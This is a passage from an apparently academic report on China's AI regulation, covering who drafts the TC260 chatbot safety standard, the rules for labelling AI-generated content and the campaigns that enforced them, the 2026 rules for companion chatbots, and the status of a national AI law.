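The October 2023 draft banned errors in chatbots' answers, although the agencies had removed a similar demand from the Interim Measures three months earlier. TC260 then softened its text in the same way. Removing the duty to file again may help explain why so few model updates appear in the CAC's published lists. The Interim Measures did not change between these versions of the standard, so companies' likely costs rose or fell only because of TC260's drafting.

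Most of the changes made compliance easier, but the last version also added work. It requires checks for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave), sets rules for models that run on phones, and lists the records for assessors to inspect for each requirement. For example, if training data contain personal information, an assessor takes a sample and checks that the people concerned consented or that the law allowed the use on other grounds.

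### Who writes the standard

Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chaired TC260 in March 2026, according to a meeting agenda from SESEC (2026). But the CAC shares leadership of the committee with the Standardization Administration and the MIIT (SESEC 2024). The MIIT also has influence through the committee's secretariat, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which is a research body under the ministry (SESEC, *TC260 Standards Week 2026*).

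Companies have long had seats on the committee. The Paypers' *China takes new move in drafting cybersecurity rules* reported that it had grown from 48 to 81 members, mostly officials and people from Chinese technology companies. Microsoft and Cisco were also members at the time.

The committee does much of its work in specialised groups, including one on emerging technology. The groups meet during "standards weeks" to discuss drafts and propose new projects. More than 900 Chinese participants attended the one in Kunming in September 2025, where officials from the CAC and the market regulator set out priorities, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming*. The results were expected to inform the next year's work plan.

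GB/T 45654 lists 41 organisations as drafters, 23 of them companies. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business, Huawei's cloud business and Ant Group had already helped draft TC260-003, and DeepSeek joined for the national standard. No foreign company is on the list. The other 18 drafters are universities, laboratories and state institutes. Several ministries take part through the state institutes, which include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the NDRC's State Information Center.

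Individual scholars can also influence more than one stage. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, is a named drafter of both TC260-003 and GB/T 45654. According to the title of an article by Zhang, failure to develop is the greatest threat to security. Singer and Sheehan treat that title as a summary of the softer policy after 2022. However, the drafter lists do not show who wrote or opposed a clause, and some of the organisations may have contributed little.

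### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary. The Chinese original, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), puts most of the test numbers in an annex marked as informative, including the refusal rates and the minimum sizes of the banks. The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text.

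These numbers have force because a chatbot must pass model filing before launch. Under TC260-003, companies were to carry out the assessment when they filed and submit a report signed by their legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality. GB/T 45654 lists filing as one of the tasks it supports. Pi and colleagues include technical standards in the legal basis of the Chinese system. Guangdong expects the 10,000 keywords even though the standard lists them only for reference.

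Companies also have legal reasons to comply. Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that following a recommended standard can create a presumption of legal compliance or serve as favourable evidence in court. Other standards can extend the reach of GB/T 45654. For example, a 2025 industry-association standard on generative AI for minors lists it among the documents needed to apply that standard.

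A failed item did not automatically end an application under TC260-003. A company could explain that a different measure achieved the same result, or describe what it had done so far and how it planned to meet the requirement. The report would then state that the company "partially" met the requirements, but TC260-003 did not specify whether officials should approve such a model. This left provincial offices and the CAC with considerable discretion even after TC260 had set exact pass marks.

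### Rival committees

Several other bodies write AI standards. The national committee for information technology, TC28, has an AI subcommittee, SC42. TC28's chairman comes from the MIIT, and its vice-chairmen include officials from the military's equipment department and the defence-industry regulator, according to SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026).

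In December 2024 the MIIT set up a separate AI committee, MIIT/TC01, with 41 members. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) lists members from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, and a remit that includes large language models, model evaluation and risk management. A year later the committee had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 standards had passed review in its working groups. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes possible competition with SC42, which had already produced more than 80 standards.

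The documents overlap in subject more than they conflict, and none seems to set a different pass mark for the answers that GB/T 45654 tests. Two months before that standard, the market regulator (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issued *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), a national standard for testing how well large models understand and generate content. A developer may therefore face separate tests of ability and safety. In July 2025 the Internet Society of China's *Guidelines for compliance management for general-purpose foundational model of artificial intelligence* (2025) added advice on how a developer should organise its compliance work.

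The agencies have tried to coordinate. In 2024, the MIIT issued a plan for AI standards with the CAC and other bodies, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. Even if the MIIT's committee wrote a competing safety test, companies would still have to satisfy the CAC's officials before launching a chatbot, so TC260 would probably keep its advantage for public chatbots. The MIIT's committee has more room to set standards in industrial AI, where companies often need no filing.

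### Company influence or CAC decisions?

Companies help write the test they must pass, which gives them an opportunity to weaken it. Many changes after October 2023 favoured them, such as dropping the ban on errors and the duty to file again. GB/T 45654 also lets each provider set its own limit on repeated requests for forbidden content, which TC260-003 had fixed at three in a row or five in a day.

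TC260 seems to have carried out decisions the CAC had already made about what political content a chatbot may not produce. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* finds that the draft's prohibitions generally match the CAC's earlier rule on online content, though they do not copy all of it. TC260 kept all 31 risks and the 90% pass mark in every version, even as more companies joined the drafting.

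Companies and institutes probably had more influence over how to measure compliance and how much work it would take. The evidence is indirect, because the easier terms also suited the MIIT, whose institute runs the secretariat, and matched the leadership's concern about growth. Large developers may also accept costly tests that smaller rivals find harder to afford. The unchanged pass marks do not rule out company influence, since engineers may have told the CAC before TC260 published its first draft what their models could achieve.

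## Labels on AI-generated content and the enforcement campaigns of 2025 and 2026

A model that passes TC260's tests can still be used to make a convincing video of a flood that never happened. Chinese regulators deal with this risk mainly through labels, which warn viewers that content is AI-generated and help officials trace who made it.

The first rules devoted to synthetic media were the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the deep synthesis rules), in force since 10 January 2023. The CAC, the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued them. "Deep synthesis" covers software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people, so Xie, Ren and Zhou think the rules can apply to short-video platforms, dubbing apps and virtual pop idols. Providers had to put a prominent label on content that could confuse or mislead the public. *An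 Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, in its 2026 summary of the rules, also lists a consent requirement for editing someone's face or voice.

But the deep synthesis rules did not specify how big a label should be or how long it should stay on screen. They made the company whose software produced the content responsible for labelling it, and gave no comparable task to the platforms where most people see fake videos. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* reports that companies were frustrated by the lack of practical guidance and that regulators knew it. The evidence that the rules fell short comes more from these gaps and the regulators' decision to write a second set than from any count of unlabelled deepfakes.

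### The 2025 measures and their standard

The CAC published a draft of the rules in September 2024. It released the final Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labelling Measures) in March 2025, with the broadcasting regulator as an additional signatory. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes them as implementing labelling duties contained in earlier rules.

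The exact requirements are in a national standard, GB 45438-2025, that took effect the same day. Companies had waited months for TC260 to explain what the Interim Measures meant by "effective measures", but this time they got the rule and the technical details together. The standard is also legally binding, unlike the one for testing chatbots. Geopolitechs argues that such a document can matter more to a company's compliance staff than the law itself. This supports the view that standards define what rules mean in practice. It is weaker evidence that standards committees have independent power, because the standard's foreword names the CAC, under its Party title, as the body that proposed and manages it.

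A visible label on a picture or video must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "generated" or "synthesised". The height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. In a video, the label must appear on the opening frame and last at least two seconds. A sound recording can carry either a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long-short-short), which few listeners are likely to recognise.

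The hidden label is an entry in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a picture or video. It records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it and the item's unique number. The Labelling Measures also encourage companies to embed an invisible watermark in the picture or sound itself, but the standard does not require it.

AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) requires companies that generate content to label it and platforms to check for the labels. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. Developers submit similar materials when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment, so labelling is also part of the approval process. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or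 supply tools for doing so.

The Labelling Measures contain no penalties of their own. Under Article 13, the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations using other laws and rules.

### One video from generation to upload

A company whose AI service generates a video must put a visible label at the start and write a hidden one into the file. Article 9 allows the company to provide a copy without the visible label if the user requests it and the service agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The article makes no such exception for the hidden label.

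The user then shortens the clip in another program and adds music. Either label can disappear at this stage, even if the user doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The visible label may have lasted only two seconds, so cutting the clip can remove it. Science and Technology Daily's *隐形水印上线，AI写作开始留痕* (2026) notes that files can also lose their metadata during editing, conversion or uploading. It refers to C2PA, an international metadata standard, but China's hidden labels are also metadata and have the same weakness.

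When the user uploads the clip, the platform has to decide which notice to show beside it. The table combines Article 6 of the Labelling Measures with the codes in the standard.

| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label identifying the clip as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
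| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | None | None |

The platform adds its name and a reference number to the metadata of any clip in the first three rows. If someone reposts the clip on another platform, that platform can read the record if it is still intact. A clip in the last row looks like ordinary footage.

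Platforms have since made it harder to skip the user's declaration. From 14 June 2026 the major short-video platforms required uploaders to choose one of six content tags, including "contains AI-generated content", according to Zhang Xiaowen's commentary *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026). Platforms were not to distribute videos without the proper label. A compulsory choice helps with people who forget or never knew about the duty to declare AI content, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as real can still choose the wrong tag.

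### How much AI content carries a label?

There is very little independent evidence on how often platforms label AI content, in China or elsewhere. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of platforms under EU law, began with the EU's database of moderation decisions. Only Instagram's entries could be usefully broken down, and the database could not show how much synthetic media the platforms identified, labelled or removed. The study therefore had to test the platforms from outside.

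The nearest Chinese equivalent is a small newspaper test from June 2026, reported by Yin (2026) in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*. Several platforms flagged unaltered AI pictures within ten minutes but missed altered copies. The test used only a few pictures, too few to estimate what share of AI content the platforms label overall.

Official figures suggest that many short videos had missing or incorrect labels. The CAC began a campaign on short-video labelling in May 2026. According to its notice of 10 July, the main platforms had by then corrected or added labels 1.275 million times, removed 241,000 videos and acted against 21,000 accounts. But the campaign also covered staged scenes filmed with real people, and the cases in the notice are of this kind, such as invented rescues and a supposed single father delivering food with his child. Nobody outside the CAC and the platforms can tell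 how many of the 1.275 million label changes involved AI.

Advertisers can have a commercial reason to leave labels off. Zhang Wenzhang's *斩断AI隐标背后的灰色利益链* (China Consumer News, 2026) describes AI-made "chairmen" who promise results and digital humans who perform medical miracles. Zhang argues that sellers deliberately hide the use of AI as one step in a planned process that runs from advert to sale. He does not estimate how common these violations are.

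Platforms also penalise people who have not used AI. A user named Tang posted original writing, and an algorithm classified it as unlabelled AI content. The platform hid the post, barred Tang from posting and rejected Tang's appeal. The platform argued in court that its detection method was a trade secret. The Beijing Internet Court ruled that the platform had to give a reasonable explanation, and that it was unrealistic to demand drafts of something written on the spot. It ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records, as Fei (2026) reports in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章*.

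The court received 311 disputes over platforms' penalties in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. These include disputes over online shops and livestreams, so the increase is weak evidence about labelling in particular. Tang's case does point to an incentive for platforms to hide too much, because missing a fake risks trouble with the CAC, while hiding a genuine post usually risks only a complaint from its author.

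### The penalties for Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng

On 28 April 2026, almost eight months after the Labelling Measures took effect, the CAC named three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI content effectively. They were the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut; Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to AI characters; and Jimeng, which generates images and videos. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law as well as the rules on generative AI and labelling (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*).

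Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that the CAC gave no details of these penalties, so the public record contains no fine and no named employee. It is also unclear what the products had done wrong, because the CAC's description would fit a missing visible label, a faulty metadata entry or a download lacking both the label and the metadata.

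The CAC could probably have gone further. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan for serious violations (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). Even the maximum fine would be a minor expense for ByteDance. The company may worry more about being publicly named and having to explain the failure to officials who also approve its future products.

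Press accounts differ on who took the initiative. Jiang reports that the local authorities had already acted, while TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that they had been told to act swiftly. If TechNode is right, the local office may have needed pressure from the CAC to discipline one of the country's most important technology companies. But central and local offices often prepare such cases together, and a single announcement is not enough to establish whether the local office was reluctant.

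### The national campaigns

The CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI in the spring and summer of 2025, which included Shanghai's clean-up of AI agents. The campaign began before the Labelling Measures took effect, so inspectors looking for missing labels had to rely on older, vaguer rules.

In February 2026, the authorities reported on a campaign aimed mainly at unlabelled AI-generated content. They had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included invented incidents and the impersonation of public figures, so many of these posts would have been punishable even with a label.

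Two days after it named the ByteDance products, the CAC announced a broader four-month campaign. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of literary classics and "digital swill" (muddled, low-grade AI content) among the campaign's targets. The CAC also planned to check whether AI models had completed their registration and safety reviews, and whether their training data was secure.

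By 2 September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) attributes these totals to the campaign as a whole. The CAC's own notice, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), gives them when describing the second phase and does not make clear whether they include the first.

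The notice also describes what four local offices did. Beijing had platforms upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned content. Shanghai pushed platforms to inspect themselves and published material to help the public recognise the risks of AI. Zhejiang gave its main platforms individual compliance advice and punished some AI apps, while Guangdong called companies to a meeting and followed up on violations app by app. Xinhua calls these differing approaches to enforcement, but the differences are in method and do not show that one province was stricter than another. The notice presents all four offices as examples of good work, so a province that did very little would not be included.

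The CAC grouped its example cases under seven headings, from fake disaster footage to AI software that runs accounts and posts comments while posing as real people. None of the headings covers missing labels, and the notice mentions labelling only as something that chatbot companies such as ByteDance and Baidu had improved. The figure of 5.61 million items is therefore not a count of unlabelled content.

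### What the totals measure

The totals measure the authorities' and platforms' activity, as the CAC chose to report it. The notice does not define an "item", which could be a comment, a picture or a long video. It partly masks the names of the accounts and apps, and says only that most of the accounts were dealt with under the law and the platforms' terms. It lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as measures against AI products whose operators refused to make changes, but does not say how often officials used each.

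The September total is about ten times February's, but this does not show that violations became more common, because the later campaign covered more kinds of content and more people were using the technology. China had over 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). Judging whether enforcement was working would require the share of AI content that broke the rules before and after the campaign, which nobody has published.

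The figures also don't show which actions were mistakes. The decision against Tang's post would have looked like a success in a platform's statistics until the court overturned it. Platforms and local offices have reason to report large numbers to their superiors during a campaign, and removing a doubtful post adds as much to the total as removing a dangerous fake.

### Campaigns and routine inspection

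A campaign can get companies to act quickly. During the 2026 drive, platforms enlarged their databases of faces, voices and known violations, and phone makers' app stores retested apps they had already accepted. Some of these changes could last, because a company that has paid for a detection system has little reason to scrap it when the campaign ends. But the CAC has reported only what companies installed, not how well it works.

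At least one kind of violation recurred after a round of deletions. By early March 2026, WeChat and Douyin had removed thousands of AI videos that distorted classic literature and cartoon characters, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Content on Chinese Platforms Causes Harm and Triggers Regulatory Crackdown* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports. The CAC targeted such videos again in April, and they were the first group of cases in its September notice. The September accounts may have been new, and the earlier removals may still have kept the number of videos down.

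Labelling rules are easier to enforce through routine inspection than most AI rules. Software can check every upload for a metadata entry, and an official can download a test video from Jimeng at any time and look for the label. Routine checks may have caught ByteDance, since the CAC attributed the case to recent inspections and announced it before the spring campaign began. Campaigns are more useful against invented disasters or impersonation, where someone has to judge the content and offenders keep changing their methods.

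Supporters of the implementation-gap explanation can point out that leading products were still breaking a clear, binding rule eight months after it took effect, and that the CAC needed repeated campaigns to get platforms to apply it. Supporters of the centralisation thesis can point out that, in the same campaigns, the CAC set the targets, provincial offices and nearly every large platform responded within months, and the announcement included ByteDance's products despite the company's size.

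Neither explanation fits all the details. If the centre were as dominant as the centralisation thesis holds, ByteDance would probably have received a harsher penalty than warnings and a summons, unless the leadership cared little about labels. If the implementation-gap explanation were right, there would be long quiet periods between campaigns, but 2026 had few. The February drive, the April penalties, the short-video push and the four-month campaign made enforcement nearly continuous, more like the recurring environmental inspections than the older cycle of neglect and crackdown.

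The months after a campaign would be the best time to compare the two explanations. Researchers could upload the same kinds of AI video to the same platforms every month and record what share the platforms labeled. If the share fell each time a campaign ended, companies would be waiting the regulators out. If it held steady, that would suggest that central pressure had changed how the platforms work, although it could also mean that detection software had become cheap enough to leave running.

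## The rules for human-like chatbots

A label tells people that a voice or picture is artificial, but it does much less for someone who has grown attached to a companion they know is a chatbot. The CAC published a draft rule about this attachment on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the companion rules), appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. The CAC issued it jointly with the NDRC, the MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation.

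Companion apps let a user talk for months to a virtual lover, friend or relative that remembers earlier conversations. Some users have recreated dead partners or parents. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that nearly half of the more than 8,500 schoolchildren in a 2025 survey turned to AI when something troubled them.

Regulators had acted against companion apps before they had a rule, as they had with ByteDance's news app in 2018. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that Shanghai's CAC office summoned the app Zhumengdao in June 2025 over suggestive content that harmed minors. Angela Zhang, the law professor who reads the 2023 rule as a signal, told Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, that psychological risks seen in the United States gave Beijing a strong incentive to tighten control. Fu also reports that some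 users suspect the government wants women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, point out that in 2025 the State Council called for faster development of "companion" applications. The CAC was therefore restricting an industry that the State Council wanted to grow.

### What changed between December and April

The table compares the CAC's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), with the final text as the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) translated it into Japanese.

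| Subject | CAC draft, December 2025 | Five-agency text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people | Only services with continuous emotional interaction; customer service, work, study and research tools without it are exempt |
| Two hours of continuous use | Pop-up reminds the user to pause | Message or pop-up, repeated every two hours, reminds the user to watch the time |
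| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; parents must consent to other human-like services for under-14s |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other specific people they know | Ban removed; providers give prominent risk warnings and respond to requests for help |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversations | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
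| Clear threat of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over the chat; provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Provider intervenes with suitable help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Safety assessment | At launch, after major changes, where there are safety risks, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Same user thresholds; CAC offices at provincial level or above can also order one |
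| Fines where higher laws are silent | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The human takeover was probably the most expensive clause in the draft, because companies would have needed staff on duty day and night. Those staff would also have read users' most private messages. The final text lets the company choose the form of help, so an automated reply with a hotline number may be enough, provided the company also alerts the user's contact. The duty to alert a contact now extends to serious financial losses, and companies must ask users in general for a guardian's or emergency contact's details, which the draft required only from minors and older people. Adults who confide in a chatbot to avoid telling their family may object to this.

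The final April text bans virtual partners for minors but relaxes the rules on parental consent. Under the draft, a twelve-year-old could have had a virtual boyfriend if a parent agreed. The final text forbids this for anyone under 18, but users aged 14 to 17 no longer need a parent's permission for other human-like services, which presumably include virtual friends. The draft also required providers to switch suspected minors to a restricted mode, whereas the final text requires this only once the provider has identified a user as a minor.

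Older people lost the draft's strongest protection. It would have prevented a widow, for example, from talking to a chatbot that imitated her husband, which some older people may want to do. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, so companies had a large market to lose.

Under the draft, a company needed separate consent before it could train a model on any conversation. Now it needs that consent only for messages that contain sensitive personal information, such as details of a user's health, so it must first decide which messages those are. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a company has asked for consent than whether it has sorted millions of messages correctly.

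The user thresholds for safety assessments did not change, but they matter less than they seem to. Launching any covered service already requires an assessment, so the thresholds mainly affect services that grow after launch. According to Just Security, the assessment does not list emotional dependence, the main harm the rule addresses, as a separate item.

The agencies also lengthened the list of forbidden political content, as they had in 2023. They added support for domestic chips and algorithms, and added the care of young children to the list of encouraged uses, although the same text bans virtual relatives for minors.

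### Which objections the agencies met

The draft caused "heated discussion" among China's AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The comment that most clearly matches a later change was about the rules' scope. Eight days after the draft appeared, Jia and Long (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, suggested that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition. The final text added the word "continuous" and a list of exempt tools.

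That only partly met the objection. Dong and Wang still find the key concepts poorly defined in the final version. They also want the rules to distinguish companies that run a companion service from those that only supply its technology, and to consider a user's mental condition as well as age. Under the present text, a depressed 30-year-old gets the general crisis measures but none of the extra protection for minors or older people.

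Foreign observers were fairly sympathetic to the aim. SESEC described the draft as an attempt to keep AI from becoming a tool that "alienates human emotions". A Just Security article published after the rule took effect argues that American lawmakers should also treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults, though it finds the Chinese text ambiguous.

Some of the pressure during the comment period was for more control. In January, *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reported on the successful prosecution of the people behind Alien Chat, a companion app that produced sexually explicit conversations. The case led legal experts to call for clearer safety protocols.

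Companies' own submissions are harder to trace. Companies had an obvious interest in getting the human takeover and the consent rule for training data dropped, but so did the MIIT. The evidence linking particular comments to changes is weaker than it was in 2023.

### Closed features and age checks

The largest platforms did more than the rule required. The rule does not ban virtual partners for adults, yet Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao closed its customised characters to everyone on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed on 15 July. In March, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, though many of them had presumably never created a character. Southern Metropolis Daily's *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！* (2026) quotes a notice in which Doubao attributed the closure to "product function adjustments". A companion app from NetEase Cloud Music shut down on 14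 July, and its customer service called this a normal business decision. The dates cast doubt on both explanations.

In Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), Zhang Linghan, the law professor who helped draft the chatbot safety standard, gave a more convincing reason. Users had built too many characters for a platform to check each one, and a character made for office work could drift into emotional companionship, so closing the whole feature was safer. Zhang also said that platforms had no numerical test for when a chatbot is encouraging addiction, or when a user's distress requires a person to step in.

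ByteDance stayed in the business by sending Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, which the CAC had penalised over labels in April. Users had until 15 October to move their data. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the rule took effect, still said only that the app "may" require age verification, according to Just Security. The app's restricted mode for minors had four characters left, all tutors.

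Smaller apps varied much more. MoMood suspended its service in May and came back with an age check and a form for guardians' details. Some platforms now lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., which the rule does not require. Another app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, added identity checks, but after 15 July reporters still found sexualised characters in its library, including one whose profile gave her age as 16. Children can also get around real-name checks by registering with a parent's identity number.

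Many adults were upset. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her virtual boyfriend over two years and told Fu that she cried for days after losing him. Others tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old conversations to different apps. The final text may have helped them a little, because it gives users the right to copy their chat history, whereas the draft only let them delete it.

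### Enforcement before and after July

Local officials acted before the rule took effect. After Southern Metropolis Daily tested several companion apps in April and May, the CAC office in Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, told the operator of EchoMe to withdraw it from app stores and fix it. EchoMe had not returned by 21 July. In June, Shanghai announced that a wider campaign had removed more than 14,000 AI characters and agents. In July, the CAC made harmful AI characters a target of its national campaign to protect minors.

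Penalties under the companion rules are harder to find. In mid-September the CAC publicised ten recent cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), and none cites the rules. The closest case involves a company in Sichuan whose WeChat mini-program offered AI chat and image generation without labels or a proper safety assessment. Officials took the mini-program offline under older rules. Two months is a short time to investigate and punish a company, so the absence of cases is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

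Officials also lacked a detailed test to apply. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported that TC260 was planning practical guidelines on human-like services while the CAC prepared its draft. But on the day the rules took effect, Fan Kefeng of the MIIT institute that runs TC260's secretariat was still calling for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). Companies had received the labelling rule and its standard together, but for human-like services they had to guess how to comply. Their responses ranged from closing a feature altogether to changing very little.

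### Did the pattern of 2023 repeat itself?

The process partly followed the earlier pattern. The CAC again wrote a demanding draft alone, economic ministries joined it, and the final text dropped several of the duties that would have cost companies most. The requirement for a human to take over conversations was removed despite its role in suicide prevention, as was the ban on imitating older people's relatives, despite concern for older users.

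The final text is tougher than the draft on child protection and punishment. Its ban on virtual partners for minors is stricter than anything in the draft, and a *People's Daily* commentary, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, supported it. The agencies also added a fine in 2026, whereas in 2023 they had removed the one in the draft. Child protection therefore seems to have met little resistance as a goal, but the usual resistance wherever it required staff, data or parental consent.

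The fines don't fit the bargaining explanation well. The NDRC and the MIIT signed both rules, so if their involvement explains why the fine was dropped in 2023, the rule issued three years later should not have included one. A change in the leadership's priorities fits better, since worries about growth were acute in 2023 and DeepSeek's success later gave leaders more reason for confidence. But the ministries may have cared less this time, because companion apps are a small part of the AI industry and 200,000 yuan is a small sum.

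The new case also weakens two earlier inferences about agencies' influence. Sheehan credited the market regulator with the competition article of 2022, but this time the regulator signed a text with no competition clause. Angela Zhang treated a citation of the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as evidence of MOST's influence in 2023. The final text fits her reading, since it does not name the law and MOST did not sign it, but the CAC's December draft cited the law before any ministry had signed.

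Neither the education ministry nor the health commission signed the rule, even though it concerns children and mental health. If the CAC collects signatures mainly to bring in other agencies' expertise and enforcement powers, these two should have been among its first choices. The agencies that did sign look more like those with a stake in the industry or in public order.

The opening-bid explanation fits no better, because the CAC later added a ban and a fine. Bargaining still explains well where the text became softer, but so would a State Council preference for more companion apps. TC260's guidelines may help show which explanation is right. If they require trained staff to step in when a user threatens suicide, the CAC will have regained, through a committee it helps lead, what it gave up in April. If they leave the choice to companies, the CAC, or someone above it, was probably content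 to make the concession.

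## The national AI law that has not been passed

Because the companion rules are department rules, they could carry only modest fines of their own. A national AI law could set heavier penalties, name a lead regulator and cover AI that companies use only in-house. The State Council first planned such a law in June 2023. In November 2026 China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

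### Where the law stood from 2023 to 2026

For a law of this kind, a ministry usually writes the draft, the State Council submits it, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress reviews and passes it. The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a yearly plan. The Standing Committee puts bills it expects to review that year on one of its two main lists. Preparatory projects rank below these, and NPC Observer (2024) describes them as likely to become law eventually but unlikely to come up that year. An instruction to research a subject is weaker still, because it does not commit anyone to producing a text.

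| Year | State Council's plan | Standing Committee's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prepare a draft AI law for review | Five-year plan: no AI law among 130 named projects |
| 2024 | Submit a draft AI law for review | Research AI's "healthy development" |
| 2025 | Advance legislative work on AI's healthy development | Preparatory project |
| 2026 | Accelerate comprehensive legislation on AI's healthy development | Preparatory project: research and drafting, with review "as circumstances allow" |

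The State Council released its 2023 plan on 6 June, a month before the agencies issued the Interim Measures. Caixin Global (2023) linked the planned law to the spread of ChatGPT and similar tools. In September the Standing Committee published its plan for the term ending in 2028 (translated by NPC Observer, 2023). The plan listed 79 bills that were nearly ready and 51 to submit when conditions were ripe. It mentioned AI only in a general clause, which left room for any laws needed for AI's healthy development "at the appropriate time". The Party's central leadership has to approve these five-year plans, so the omission was probably not an oversight by the legislature's staff.

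Lawyers at Akin Gump took the State Council's wording seriously, and their *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) told clients that it would submit a draft AI law that year. But the Standing Committee's 2024 plan only called for research, and grouped AI with taxation and internet governance.

By 2025 the State Council no longer promised a draft, while the legislature had moved AI up to a preparatory project. Lawmakers had not begun reviewing a text, although BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* translates this category as "preliminary review project", which suggests that they had.

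The Standing Committee's plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*, lists 34 bills for review, including a financial law and one on protecting Antarctica. AI is instead listed at the end of the preparatory projects, with online abuse and support for farming. Under the plan, "the relevant parties" are to speed up research and drafting. The inclusion of drafting goes further than the research of 2024, but AI still has no named bill.

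In its 2026 plan, the State Council called for faster comprehensive AI legislation but did not mention submitting a draft. The tone is more energetic than in its 2023 plan, but the commitment is weaker. According to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), the State Council said in the same plan that it was preparing to submit a law against cybercrime, wording close to what it had used for AI in 2023.

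### The renewed push

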